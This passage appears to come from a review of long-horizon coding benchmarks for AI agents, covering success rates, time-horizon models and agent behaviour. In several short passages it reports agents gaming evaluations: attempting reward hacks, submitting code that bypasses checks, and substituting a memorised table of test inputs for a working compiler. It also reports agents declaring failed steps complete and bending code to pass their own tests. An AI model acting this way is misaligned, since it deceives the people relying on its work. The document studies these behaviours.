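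The average run used 27.2 million tokens and the largest used 877 million, but these figures are a poor measure of how much work an agent did. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens, and most of the rest was earlier history that the scaffold resent at every step. Claude Opus 4.7 used a median of 4.4 million tokens per run in a small open-source scaffold and 21.9 million in Claude Code. Runs that used more tokens didn't pass more often, either. Among runs at the same task, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%.

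In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards reward hacking, such as opening a solution file, and in 10.2% it submitted work that contained a way around the checks. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 of those submissions. GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. These rates are minimums, because the audit could only find cheating that left traces.

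Each setup had 100 runs. At a pass rate of 30%, the standard error from chance alone is four or five percentage points, and the uncertainty is larger than that because there are only 20 tasks, so a small difference between two setups is weak evidence that one is better.

### Steps that build on the agent's own code

In SWE-Marathon the agent receives the whole project at once. Developers more often make one request, look at the result and then make another, so mistakes in the early code affect everything that comes later. *Multi-Step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark of 69 tasks that follow this pattern. Each task is a chain of 5 to 15 steps, with 574 steps in all. The agent has two to four hours for each step and continues from the code it left at the end of the previous one.

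In one task, the agent writes an interpreter in Java for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it one version at a time to 5.5. Version 5.3 introduced a separate type for whole numbers, which changes the results of some arithmetic, so the agent has to revise code that was correct one step earlier. Hidden tests check the new behaviour at each step, and in most tasks they also recheck the old behaviour. If a step fails, the agent still goes on to the next one, but the task counts as solved only if every step passes.

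Zeng and colleagues ran nine models four times on each task:

| Model | Tasks solved, share of runs | Solved in at least one of four runs | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5% | 15.9% | 35.8% |
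| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.0% | 8.7% | 24.4% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 2.9% | 5.8% | 22.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 13.9% |

For 38 of the 69 tasks, no model succeeded in any run. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 11.6% to 25.7%, so its lead over Fable 5.1 could easily be due to chance.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 6.9% of its runs, although its reported time horizon is about a working week. The two results are compatible because many of these tasks would take a person much longer than a week. One task starts with writing a working interpreter for PHP, a language for building websites, and the reference solution for that step alone is about 37,000 lines of C.

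The share of runs that have passed every step so far falls as a task goes on. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, it averaged 54.7% over the opening fifth of a task but only 19.2% over the final fifth. Across all nine models it fell from 34.9% to 9.0%, with the steepest drop between the first and second fifths. The share of individual steps passed, which counts later steps even after an earlier failure, fell less, from 40.7% to 27.8%.

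Failures also cluster. Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. If Opus 5.5 had an independent 56.8% chance of passing each step, it would complete an eight-step task about 1% of the time. Its actual rate is 18.5% because it does very well on some tasks and very badly on others.

The longest version-upgrade task shows the decline step by step. The agent writes a tool that applies the rules of the Ethereum blockchain, then updates it through 14 versions of those rules. With nine models and four runs each, 36 runs attempted every step:

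| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed it | 15 | 16 | 15 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Only three runs passed all 14 steps. The number of passes barely changed over the first seven steps and dropped sharply at the twelfth, when the rules began to require new kinds of transaction and cryptography. So a step's position in the chain cannot be the only reason agents failed it.

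The number of steps in a task also predicts success poorly, at least across the benchmark's four types of work. The averages in the next table come from the task list published by Zeng and colleagues.

| Type of work | Tasks | Average steps | Solved, all models | Solved, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a library's code faster | 18 | 6.3 | 15.0% | 45.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Upgrading to new versions of a standard or tool | 20 | 7.8 | 2.9% | 8.8% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
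| Moving old software to newer technology | 13 | 8.5 | 13.9% | 19.2% (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Adding the features of later releases | 18 | 10.8 | 5.1% | 12.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The tasks that move old software to newer technology have more steps on average than the version upgrades, but models solved them almost five times as often. The starting point may matter more than the number of steps. In the two types of work with the highest success rates, every task starts from a working program. All 20 version upgrades and 14 of the 18 feature tasks start from nothing or from a bare skeleton.

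The types also differ in what counts as a failure. To pass a step in the speed tasks, the agent's code has to be correct and run faster than the reference solution. An agent that makes a library three times as fast fails the step if the reference solution makes it four times as fast. The code was correct in 94.3% of those steps.

### Rebuilding whole programs

In MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI built with METR, the agent has to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. It can run the original with any input, read the documentation and try its own version on example tests, but it can't see the original source code or use the internet. According to Epoch AI, each of the 25 programs has hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of them hidden, and an attempt succeeds only if the output matches on all of them. Scoring takes place on a system that doesn't contain the original,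 so an agent can't pass by secretly running it.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with a score of 56% and GPT-5.5 scored 44%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Clark (2026) reports that agents rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once. They never did so for the other eight, which include pkl, a language for writing configuration files. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

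The best-known result is the rebuilding of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 did this in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that a software engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The rebuilt version failed one of 2,001 tests, for a rarely used command that edits dates. The attempt therefore counts as a failure under MirrorCode's rule, although Epoch AI considers the program nearly perfect.

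The models had probably seen the source code of many of these programs in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the results, but may have raised some scores.

ProgramBench, from researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard, works in a similar way with 200 programs, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, but its scores are far lower. In May, the leading models fully rebuilt 0% of the programs, according to *ProgramBench original results* (2026). The best of them, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. By August, Claude Opus 5 had fully rebuilt nine programs (4.5%), including the database engine SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, according to The Innermost Loop's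 *Welcome to August 13, 2026* (2026). That is more than four times the previous best.

A ProgramBench score depends heavily on how long the agent may work. In a different experiment, described below, Opus 5 had about 40 minutes per program. It rebuilt none of 50 programs and passed an average of 1.8% of the tests. MirrorCode allows much longer runs. One lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, and the current leaderboard allows seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt.

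In NL2Repo, the agent starts with an empty folder and a written description of a Python library, and has no original program to run. In the same experiment, three agents working alone fully solved between 34.6% and 57.7% of 26 NL2Repo tasks. These scores are higher than on ProgramBench, but NL2Repo projects are also considerably smaller.

### Extending software over many releases

Other benchmarks cover work done on software after its first version. SWE-EVO has 48 tasks taken from the release notes of seven Python projects. A typical task requires changes to 21 files and has 874 tests. GPT-5.4 solved 25% of the tasks, although the older GPT-5.2 had solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Chain links 155 upgrades of Python packages and counts the tests that passed before a step but fail after it, so a drop in its score can mean that an agent broke its own earlier work.

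In SlopCodeBench, the agent writes a small program and then extends it as new requirements arrive. In one problem, it first writes a tool that searches Python code for text patterns, then adds searches based on code structure, automatic corrections and support for more programming languages. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. The agent sees a specification with some examples but has no tests to run.

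On the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra passes the core tests at 69.4% of checkpoints and all of the current checkpoint's tests at 31.6%. It passes the current checkpoint and every earlier one at only 16.3%, or 32 checkpoints, which is the best score by that rule. An agent that solved only the first checkpoint of each of the 36 problems would have scored higher. Progress has been slow compared with other benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, scored 9.2% by the same rule, and Opus 5.5 scored 14.3%.

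*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) summarises results from two further benchmarks that compare agents starting from correct code with agents continuing from their own. In ChainSWE, which has 304 bugs arranged in 100 chains, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when every earlier bug had a correct fix, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier fixes. In SWE-Milestone, agents scored around 80% or higher when they attempted each stage separately, but the best score for a continuous run was 38%. Multi-step SWE has no comparison of this kind yet, so it isn't clear how much of the decline in its scores comes from agents' earlier coding mistakes.

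### Large projects that agents finished

Agents have finished some very large projects in the same period. In February 2026 Anthropic described a C compiler of about 100,000 lines that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in Rust over two weeks. They worked with almost no supervision, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system's core for three kinds of processor, and it passed about 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

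The compiler was not a full replacement for gcc. It still needed gcc for a small part of the code that starts Linux on an ordinary PC, and its own tools for producing the final program file were unreliable. Programs it compiled also ran more slowly than programs compiled by gcc with all optimisation switched off.

Anthropic attributes much of the project's success to the tests. Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who ran it, collected existing compiler test suites and wrote more checks when he saw the agents making particular kinds of mistakes. At first, hundreds of tests were failing, so each agent could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes.

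Carlini used gcc to let the agents look for different bugs in different files. A script compiled most of the Linux files with gcc and a random selection with the new compiler, so if the result crashed, the fault had to involve the selected files. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added an automatic check that ran before the project accepted a change.

Nine months later, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days. The system starts on a laptop, stores files, connects to a network and has windows and a login screen. Starting up is a much weaker test than passing a compiler's test suite, since a system can start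 normally and still lose files. Still, the project shows that agents can assemble a large working prototype without an original to copy.

### What parallel agents add

Both projects used many agents at once, so an agent working alone may fail on large tasks simply because it lacks help. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, tested this on 354 tasks by running three commercial coding agents with and without the ability to start *sub-agents*, which are agents that the main agent creates and gives part of the work. Each cell in the table shows the share of tasks an agent solved alone, followed by the share it solved with sub-agents.

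| Benchmark (tasks tested) | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Opus 5 | Kimi Code with Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (100) | 71% → 71% | 83% → 59% | 77% → 59% |
| RepoZero, translating small libraries (150) | 40% → 41% | 43% → 27% | 37% → 39% |
| NL2Repo (26) | 35% → 58% | 58% → 65% | 58% → 46% |
| ProgramBench (50) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| LoopsBench, long chains of dependent work (28) | 21% → 25% | 7% → 21% | 25% → 25% |

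Sub-agents did the most harm on short tasks and helped somewhat on the longest. The gains were small in absolute terms, since Claude Code's 14-point improvement on LoopsBench came from solving four more tasks. Over all the tasks, sub-agents significantly lowered the success rates of Claude Code and Kimi Code, and Codex's slight improvement could be due to chance. Using sub-agents also took 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens and increased average running time in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark.

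Li and colleagues found coordination failures in 650 of the 1,062 runs with sub-agents. In the largest group, agents interfered with each other's files, as Carlini's had done. In another case, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing genetic sequences. It wrote the shared code first, and after 17 minutes it divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents. It then waited for all of them to finish because it assumed they had two hours, and time ran out before it could combine and check their work. The program was missing several commands and passed 92 of 440 tests.

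The experiment is weak evidence against using parallel agents for weeks at a time, because its time limits were short. It does show that adding agents is not enough. In the compiler project, a person designed how the agents shared the work and could change the design when it stopped working.

### Tests available from the start

For the C compiler and the rebuilt versions of gotree, SQLite and FFmpeg, a program already existed that could give the right answer for almost any input. The agents therefore didn't have to decide what the software should do, and they could easily check whether a change had worked. Where suitable tests also existed from the start, the agents could check thousands of cases without human help.

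The benchmarks partly support the idea that tests explain the difference in results. Agents can run the original program in both MirrorCode and ProgramBench, but they score much higher in MirrorCode, which gives them example tests and large budgets. SlopCodeBench supplies no tests, and its scores are low even though its programs are small. But these benchmarks also differ in their programs, time limits and scoring rules, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tests.

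Differences between runs of the same step are better evidence. One Multi-step SWE task is to build software for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A Claude Opus 5.5 run that passed had found and built an independent test program for the protocol and fixed the bugs it revealed. A Gemini 4 Argon run that failed had checked its work against only one existing implementation. Zeng and colleagues found the same main difference between passing and failing runs of other steps.

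Visible tests can also mislead an agent. *SpecBench* (2026), from the company Weco AI, lets agents run tests that check each feature separately, while its hidden tests use the features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check filtering and grouping separately, and a hidden test might need both at once. The 30 tasks range from a small parser to the core of an operating system. The leading agents all passed nearly every visible test but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap widened by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs in place of a working compiler.

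A large project needs tests that cover how its parts work together, and these take a lot of work to provide unless a reference program exists. The successes are also a selected group, because companies publish the projects that worked, usually after one attempt, and there is no count of similar attempts that failed. The compiler and the operating system therefore show that success on large projects is possible, but not how often it happens, which a benchmark can measure.

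### Which scores can be compared

Few of the scores in this section are comparable with each other. FrontierSWE, a set of very long coding tasks that allow up to 20 hours per run, gives partial credit, so Claude Fable 5.2's 69.9% doesn't mean that the model finished 70% of the projects. Nor can that score be compared with Opus 5.5's 18.5% on Multi-step SWE. Scores on different versions of FrontierSWE aren't comparable either. Singh's *Fugu vs GLM-5.2 vs Mythos* lists 75.1% for the older Claude Opus 4.8, but that was in July, before the second version came out.

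Multi-step SWE reports the share of runs that complete a whole chain, while SlopCodeBench reports the share of checkpoints, so 18.5% on the first and 16.3% on the second measure different things. ProgramBench scores are comparable only if the time limits were similar. Epoch AI warns that MirrorCode's current leaderboard, which has 15 medium and large programs, can't be compared with the original paper, which had 25 programs and different budgets. The NL2Repo score below is for an agent that used sub-agents and was tested on a quarter of the benchmark.

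Newer models have since replaced those tested on SWE-EVO, SWE-Marathon and MirrorCode, so their scores on these benchmarks probably understate what the best agents could do in December 2026. Comparisons between models are safest on the same version of the same benchmark, with the same limits on time and tokens.

| Benchmark | Typical human time | Scoring rule | Best score and date |
|---|---|---|---|
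| SWE-Marathon | 40 to 400 hours, estimated | All hidden checks pass | Under 30% (June 2026) |
| Multi-step SWE | No estimate; agents get 10 to 60 hours | Every step passes in full | 18.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 (November 2026) |
| MirrorCode | 2 to 17 weeks for gotree; months for the hardest programs | Output matches on every test | 56%, Claude Opus 4.7 (June 2026) |
| ProgramBench | No estimate | All hidden tests pass | 4.5%, Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) |
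| NL2Repo | No estimate | All tests pass | 65%, Claude Opus 5 with sub-agents, on 26 of 104 tasks (2026) |
| SWE-EVO | No estimate | All tests pass | 25%, GPT-5.4 (2026) |
| SlopCodeBench | No estimate | Share of checkpoints passed along with all earlier ones | 16.3%, GPT-6 Astra (November 2026) |
| FrontierSWE, version 2 | No estimate; agents get up to 20 hours in version 1 | Partial credit | 69.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |

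## Why success falls as tasks get longer

Claude Opus 5.5 passes more than half of the individual steps in Multi-step SWE but completes fewer than one in five of the whole tasks. The simplest explanation is that a longer task gives the agent more chances to fail. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, turned this idea into a formula in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He assumed that an agent has the same small chance of failing for every minute the task would take a human.

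### A constant failure rate

Take an agent that has a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task. A two-hour task is like two of those hours in a row, and the agent has to get through both, so its chance is 25%. For three hours it is 12.5%. If H is the agent's time horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

p(t) = 2^(−t/H)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord calls the horizon the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The formula gives the same answer whether you count an hour's work as one task, six ten-minute tasks or sixty one-minute tasks. It also explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

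Solving p(t) = 0.8 for t gives an 80% horizon of H × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 H. The 99% horizon is about 0.0145 H. If H is 12 hours, an agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under four hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes.

METR's logistic curve has a separate number for its steepness, but this formula does not, so the ratio between the two horizons has to be 0.32 for every agent. METR's published pairs show whether it is:

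| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model with a constant failure rate | H | 0.32 H | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first figures | about 14.5 h | about 1 h | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected in March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

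Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model when Ord wrote, and he thought the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon was close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data, to fit a constant failure rate. Later models are much further from 0.32. With the first figures for Opus 4.6, a constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon at 4 hours 40 minutes instead of one hour. With the corrected figures, Opus 4.6 does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than it would with a constant failure rate. METR's fitted curve gives it an 81% chance on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a 40-hour task, while a constant failure rate would give 94% and 10%.

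Some of this flatness comes from occasional failures on trivial tasks, which distort METR's fit. Errors in the listed task lengths also distort it, because a five-hour task listed at 30 minutes looks like an easy task that the model can't do. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests a correction for each problem. Treating every task under 15 minutes as a success raises the ratio for Opus 4.6 to at least 0.22, and adjusting for errors in task lengths raises it to 0.17. Neither correction alone raises it to 0.32, though both together might close more of the gap.

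Ord himself gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which adds one number, k, to the formula:

p(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. At k = 0.6, the failure rate 100 minutes into a task is about a sixth of the rate after one minute, and the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon.

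Hamilton read this as good news. It would mean that agents become less likely to fail once they get through the early part of a task, and that people are even better at recovering from their errors. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that the failure rate falls, but he was puzzled that k for Opus 4.5 was no closer to the human value than k for other models. He had expected it to be closer because Opus 4.5 has a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon.

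The Weibull curve fits METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, and each was the better fit for seven models. But the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time) only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long the 99% horizons are.

### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

A success curve can be flat even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Suppose a test suite contains equal numbers of two kinds of task, which take people the same amount of time. An agent has a half-life of 2 hours on the first kind and 100 hours on the second.

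| Task length | Success on the first kind | Success on the second kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | 99% | 85% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 95% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 0% | 76% | 38% |

The average falls to 80% at about 1.4 hours and to 50% at about 8.3 hours, a ratio of 0.17, almost the same as GPT-5's. At 40 hours nearly all the successes come from the second kind of task, so the average falls slowly. Anyone who saw only the average would think the agent had become more reliable as it worked. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

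*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this more generally. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for GPT-5 and both Opus models, the logistic curve could come either from tasks that each have a constant failure rate or from tasks on which the failure rate rises. Hamilton's low values of k, however well they fit the data, are therefore not evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

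Strong evidence shows that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty. Near its horizon, GPT-5 consistently solved some tasks and consistently failed others. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates each task's difficulty from the results of many models and finds that a sizeable share of tasks were as hard as typical tasks 22 times as long. The evidence is weaker for the post's claim that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long. METR's Thomas Kwa replied that METR's fit already includes the hard and easy tasks at each length, and the author conceded that the post had described METR's method wrongly.

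Repeated runs can show more than the curve does about how the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant within each task, the chance that two one-hour runs both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a two-hour task of the same kind, because the agent works for two hours at the same failure rate in either case. If the rate falls during a task, the two short runs are less likely to both succeed than the long run is to succeed, because each short run has to get through the risky opening. If the rate rises, they are more likely to both succeed.

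Zhao made this comparison with METR's public data on individual runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, the evidence pointed to a rising rate. On the newer suite, nine of the ten strongest models seemed to have a rising rate when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times.

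The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. It also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. METR's data can't be used to check this last assumption because no task appears at two different lengths. A rising failure rate could therefore mean that mistakes build up during a task, or only that difficulty for the models grows faster than human working time. Researchers would have to test the same tasks at several lengths to find out which.

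### Errors that compound and errors that agents correct

Peng and colleagues propose a way to measure whether long tasks add any difficulty beyond the extra work. They separate three causes that a falling success rate can't tell apart:

- The steps of a long task may be no harder than those of a short one, but the agent has to get more of them right.
- Longer tasks may contain harder steps.
- The agent's earlier work may make its later work harder.

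One example is an agent asked to make four independent repairs. It succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it does them separately, so it should complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴) if the number of repairs is the only problem. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something about doing them together has made them harder.

The proposed test starts by dividing a long task into checkable stages, such as finding the bug, changing the database, updating the code that uses it and passing the final tests. The same agent, with the same scaffold, then attempts each stage from a prepared starting point with all earlier stages complete. Multiplying the stage success rates gives the expected success rate for the whole task. The *horizon residual* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of this expected rate to the rate the agent achieves when it does the whole task in one run. For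 the four repairs it is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41.

A residual near zero means the extra stages account for the whole fall in success. A negative residual means the agent did better in one run than its results on the separate stages predicted, perhaps because it learned something early on or went back and fixed a mistake. A positive residual is the sum of a contribution from each stage, so researchers can see where the shortfall appears. If the four repairs contributed 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, researchers would look first at the third, although the mistake that caused the shortfall could have happened earlier.

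The paper is a proposal. Peng and colleagues ran no agents, and their figures for the four repairs are invented. They reviewed nine existing studies and found none that carried out the whole procedure. Their paper therefore does not measure how much failure on long tasks remains after allowing for performance on short ones.

The procedure also has problems, most of which Peng and colleagues acknowledge. A prepared starting point can give away part of the solution, because a half-finished program shows the agent where the changes belong. An agent that attempts the stages separately may get more time in total. An agent's correct solution to the second stage may not fit the prepared starting point for the third. If the expected rate is close to zero, as it would be on many of the longest projects, the residual means very little. Two reasonable ways of dividing the same task could even give residuals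 with opposite signs, and Peng and colleagues would then draw no conclusion.

Peng and colleagues describe an experiment by Sinha and colleagues in which models had to keep track of a changing state over many turns. The researchers edited the record of a model's earlier answers to make it more or less accurate, then compared the model's next answer at the same turn. Models were more accurate when the record contained fewer mistakes. The records had the same format, so the mistakes must have caused the difference. This is direct evidence that errors lead to more errors, but the task was artificial and far simpler than software work.

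Agents also correct some of their errors, which the constant-rate formula does not account for. Kwa and colleagues compared transcripts of failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with runs by a newer model. The newer model adapted more often after a mistake, while GPT-4 tended to repeat the failed action. Both had trouble when nothing in the environment showed whether a step had worked, or when they had to seek out information.

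People may be better than agents at recovering from mistakes. In METR's data, people had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half. If they failed at a constant rate over time, their success rate would be far below 20% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. However, METR's human data combine people of different ability, which flattens the curve just as combining easy and hard tasks does.

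### Lost context and inherited code

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. On a long task, the record of commands, files and error messages can outgrow it. The scaffold then often *compacts* the record by replacing the older part with a summary, which may leave out something the agent needs later. Performance may also fall well before the window is full, as the model has more text to search through. Some researchers call this effect *context rot*.

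Peng and colleagues point to a suggestive result from SWE-Marathon, where none of the 71 runs that used compaction passed, while 8.9% of the others did. At that rate, one would expect about six of the 71 to pass. But runs that are going badly tend to last longer, so they are more likely to need compaction. To find out whether compaction does harm, researchers would have to give the same agent the same task with the full record, with a summary, and with a fresh start.

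There is better evidence that agents have trouble with code they wrote earlier. In ChainSWE, agents worked through chains of bugs, building on their own earlier fixes, and failed 663 times on bugs after the first. In 318 of those cases, the same agent solved the same bug when it started from correct code. This suggests that inherited code accounts for up to half of these failures. The true share is probably lower, because agents sometimes fail a bug on one attempt and solve it on another under the same conditions.

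An agent can do much worse on a project when it has to build on its own earlier code. In SWE-Milestone, one agent scored 93.2% on the stages of scikit-learn's development when it attempted each from a clean copy, and 21.1% when it worked through them in order on its own code. The 72-point gap is an upper estimate of the harm done by the agent's earlier code, because the agent may also have less information at the start of each stage in the continuous run.

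Multi-step SWE also reports that agents were far more likely to pass a step after a success than after a failure. Bad inherited code could explain this, but so could differences between tasks, because an agent that fails one step of a task it is bad at will probably fail the next. Zeng and colleagues plan to add runs in which each step starts from the reference solution, which would separate the two explanations.

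### Behaviour in 9,374 runs

Mehtiyev and Assunção looked for behaviour that separates successful runs from failed ones. They analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents built from 14 models and 8 scaffolds. Nearly every agent attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so they could compare agents on the same task. All 19 agents solved 29 of the tasks, none solved another 55, and some but not all solved the remaining 416.

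For each of the 19 agents, failed runs were between 14% and 112% longer than successful ones. Earlier studies had found the same pattern and treated long runs as a sign of failure, but agents also take more steps on harder tasks, whether or not they succeed. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. Successful runs were longer on 63% of the 416 tasks. Stopping runs simply because they are long would therefore end some that were going to succeed.

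The order in which agents worked was more closely related to success. Agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78), and agents that spent more of the run checking their work solved more (0.50). On one bug in the astronomy library Astropy, two agents each took 32 steps. One read the code, tried several fixes that failed, and finally passed a test. The other, built on GPT-4, edited in its first step and then alternated between edits and program errors until it stopped.

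Agents hardly adjusted these habits to the task. For small and large fixes alike, the agent built on Claude 3 Opus began editing immediately, and one built on Claude 4 Sonnet waited about nine steps. Strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on checking at every size of fix, and weak agents spent 12% to 19%. Larger changes usually need more reading and testing, so not adjusting could be one reason success falls as tasks grow. SWE-bench Verified has too few long tasks to test this.

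These correlations don't prove that reading first causes success, because the strongest models also tend to read more. One comparison suggests that instructions alone would not help the strong models much. The OpenHands scaffold has a system prompt 16 times as long as SWE-agent's and includes a detailed procedure for exploring, testing and checking. Claude 4 Sonnet did about the same amount of checking with both prompts and solved only slightly more tasks with the longer one, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained much more. One agent also solved 78% of the tasks with almost no checking.

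The study also supports the idea that some tasks are hard for models for reasons other than length. Agents that used the same newer model with different scaffolds had the same outcome on 85% to 93% of tasks, while agents that used different models with the same scaffold agreed on only 47% to 88%. Every agent failed on 12 of the small fixes, even though the best agent found the right file each time. Each agent ran only once per task, so the results don't show how often an agent would have succeeded on another try.

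### Stopping early and reporting success

Agents on Multi-step SWE rarely failed because they ran out of time. Zeng and colleagues found that only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the typical failed step used 24% to 37% of the allotted time, leaving more than an hour unused. Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro ran out of time more often, in 39% and 24% of their failed steps.

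Zeng and colleagues then classified 2,157 of the agents' final reports to see why they stopped. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it listed failing tests or missing features and stopped anyway, typically with 66 minutes left. Only 3% cited the time limit, and the remaining 19% ended without a report.

An agent's report of success was weak evidence that it had succeeded. When an agent reported a step complete with nothing missing, the step still failed the hidden tests 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. The rate was 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 82% for Grok 4.7.

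Many agents had stopped because their work passed the tests they could see or had written themselves. In a task to build software that lays out web pages, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. The public tests included 2 such cases, and the hidden tests included 22. An agent that misreads a specification also tends to write tests that confirm the misreading. In a task to build mail software, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two arguments in a command to satisfy its own test, although it had been given the official standard.

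Agents also dismissed warnings. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that its program printed "not a number" where the documentation required a zero, but accepted this because the previous version did the same. It stopped with more than three hours left.

This kind of failure fits poorly with a constant failure rate, since the fatal mistake was often visible and the agent had time to fix it. It also makes long projects harder, because a developer who receives a step that looks finished may ask for the next one, and the agent then builds on the fault.

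### The effect of more time

A longer time limit may help agents little if they stop too early, while people keep improving. METR found this pattern in 2024 with RE-Bench, its set of machine-learning research problems. The agents of that time scored higher than human experts when given a total of 2 hours, but lower when given 32. Peng and colleagues note that the comparison depends on how an agent uses its time, because it can make one long attempt or make many short ones and keep the best.

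Those agents are now history. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always reached the average score of people who had worked for eight hours. METR lists the four RE-Bench problems in its current suite that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, did not solve every time:

| RE-Bench problem | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model with reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
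| Getting a model to write better Rust code | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting how performance changes with model size | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model with faulty embeddings | 50% | 100% |

These results show that agents can now match eight hours of expert work on problems with a clear score to improve. They don't show whether agents or people would do better at 32 hours, because the people in that comparison had four times as long to improve on their eight-hour scores.

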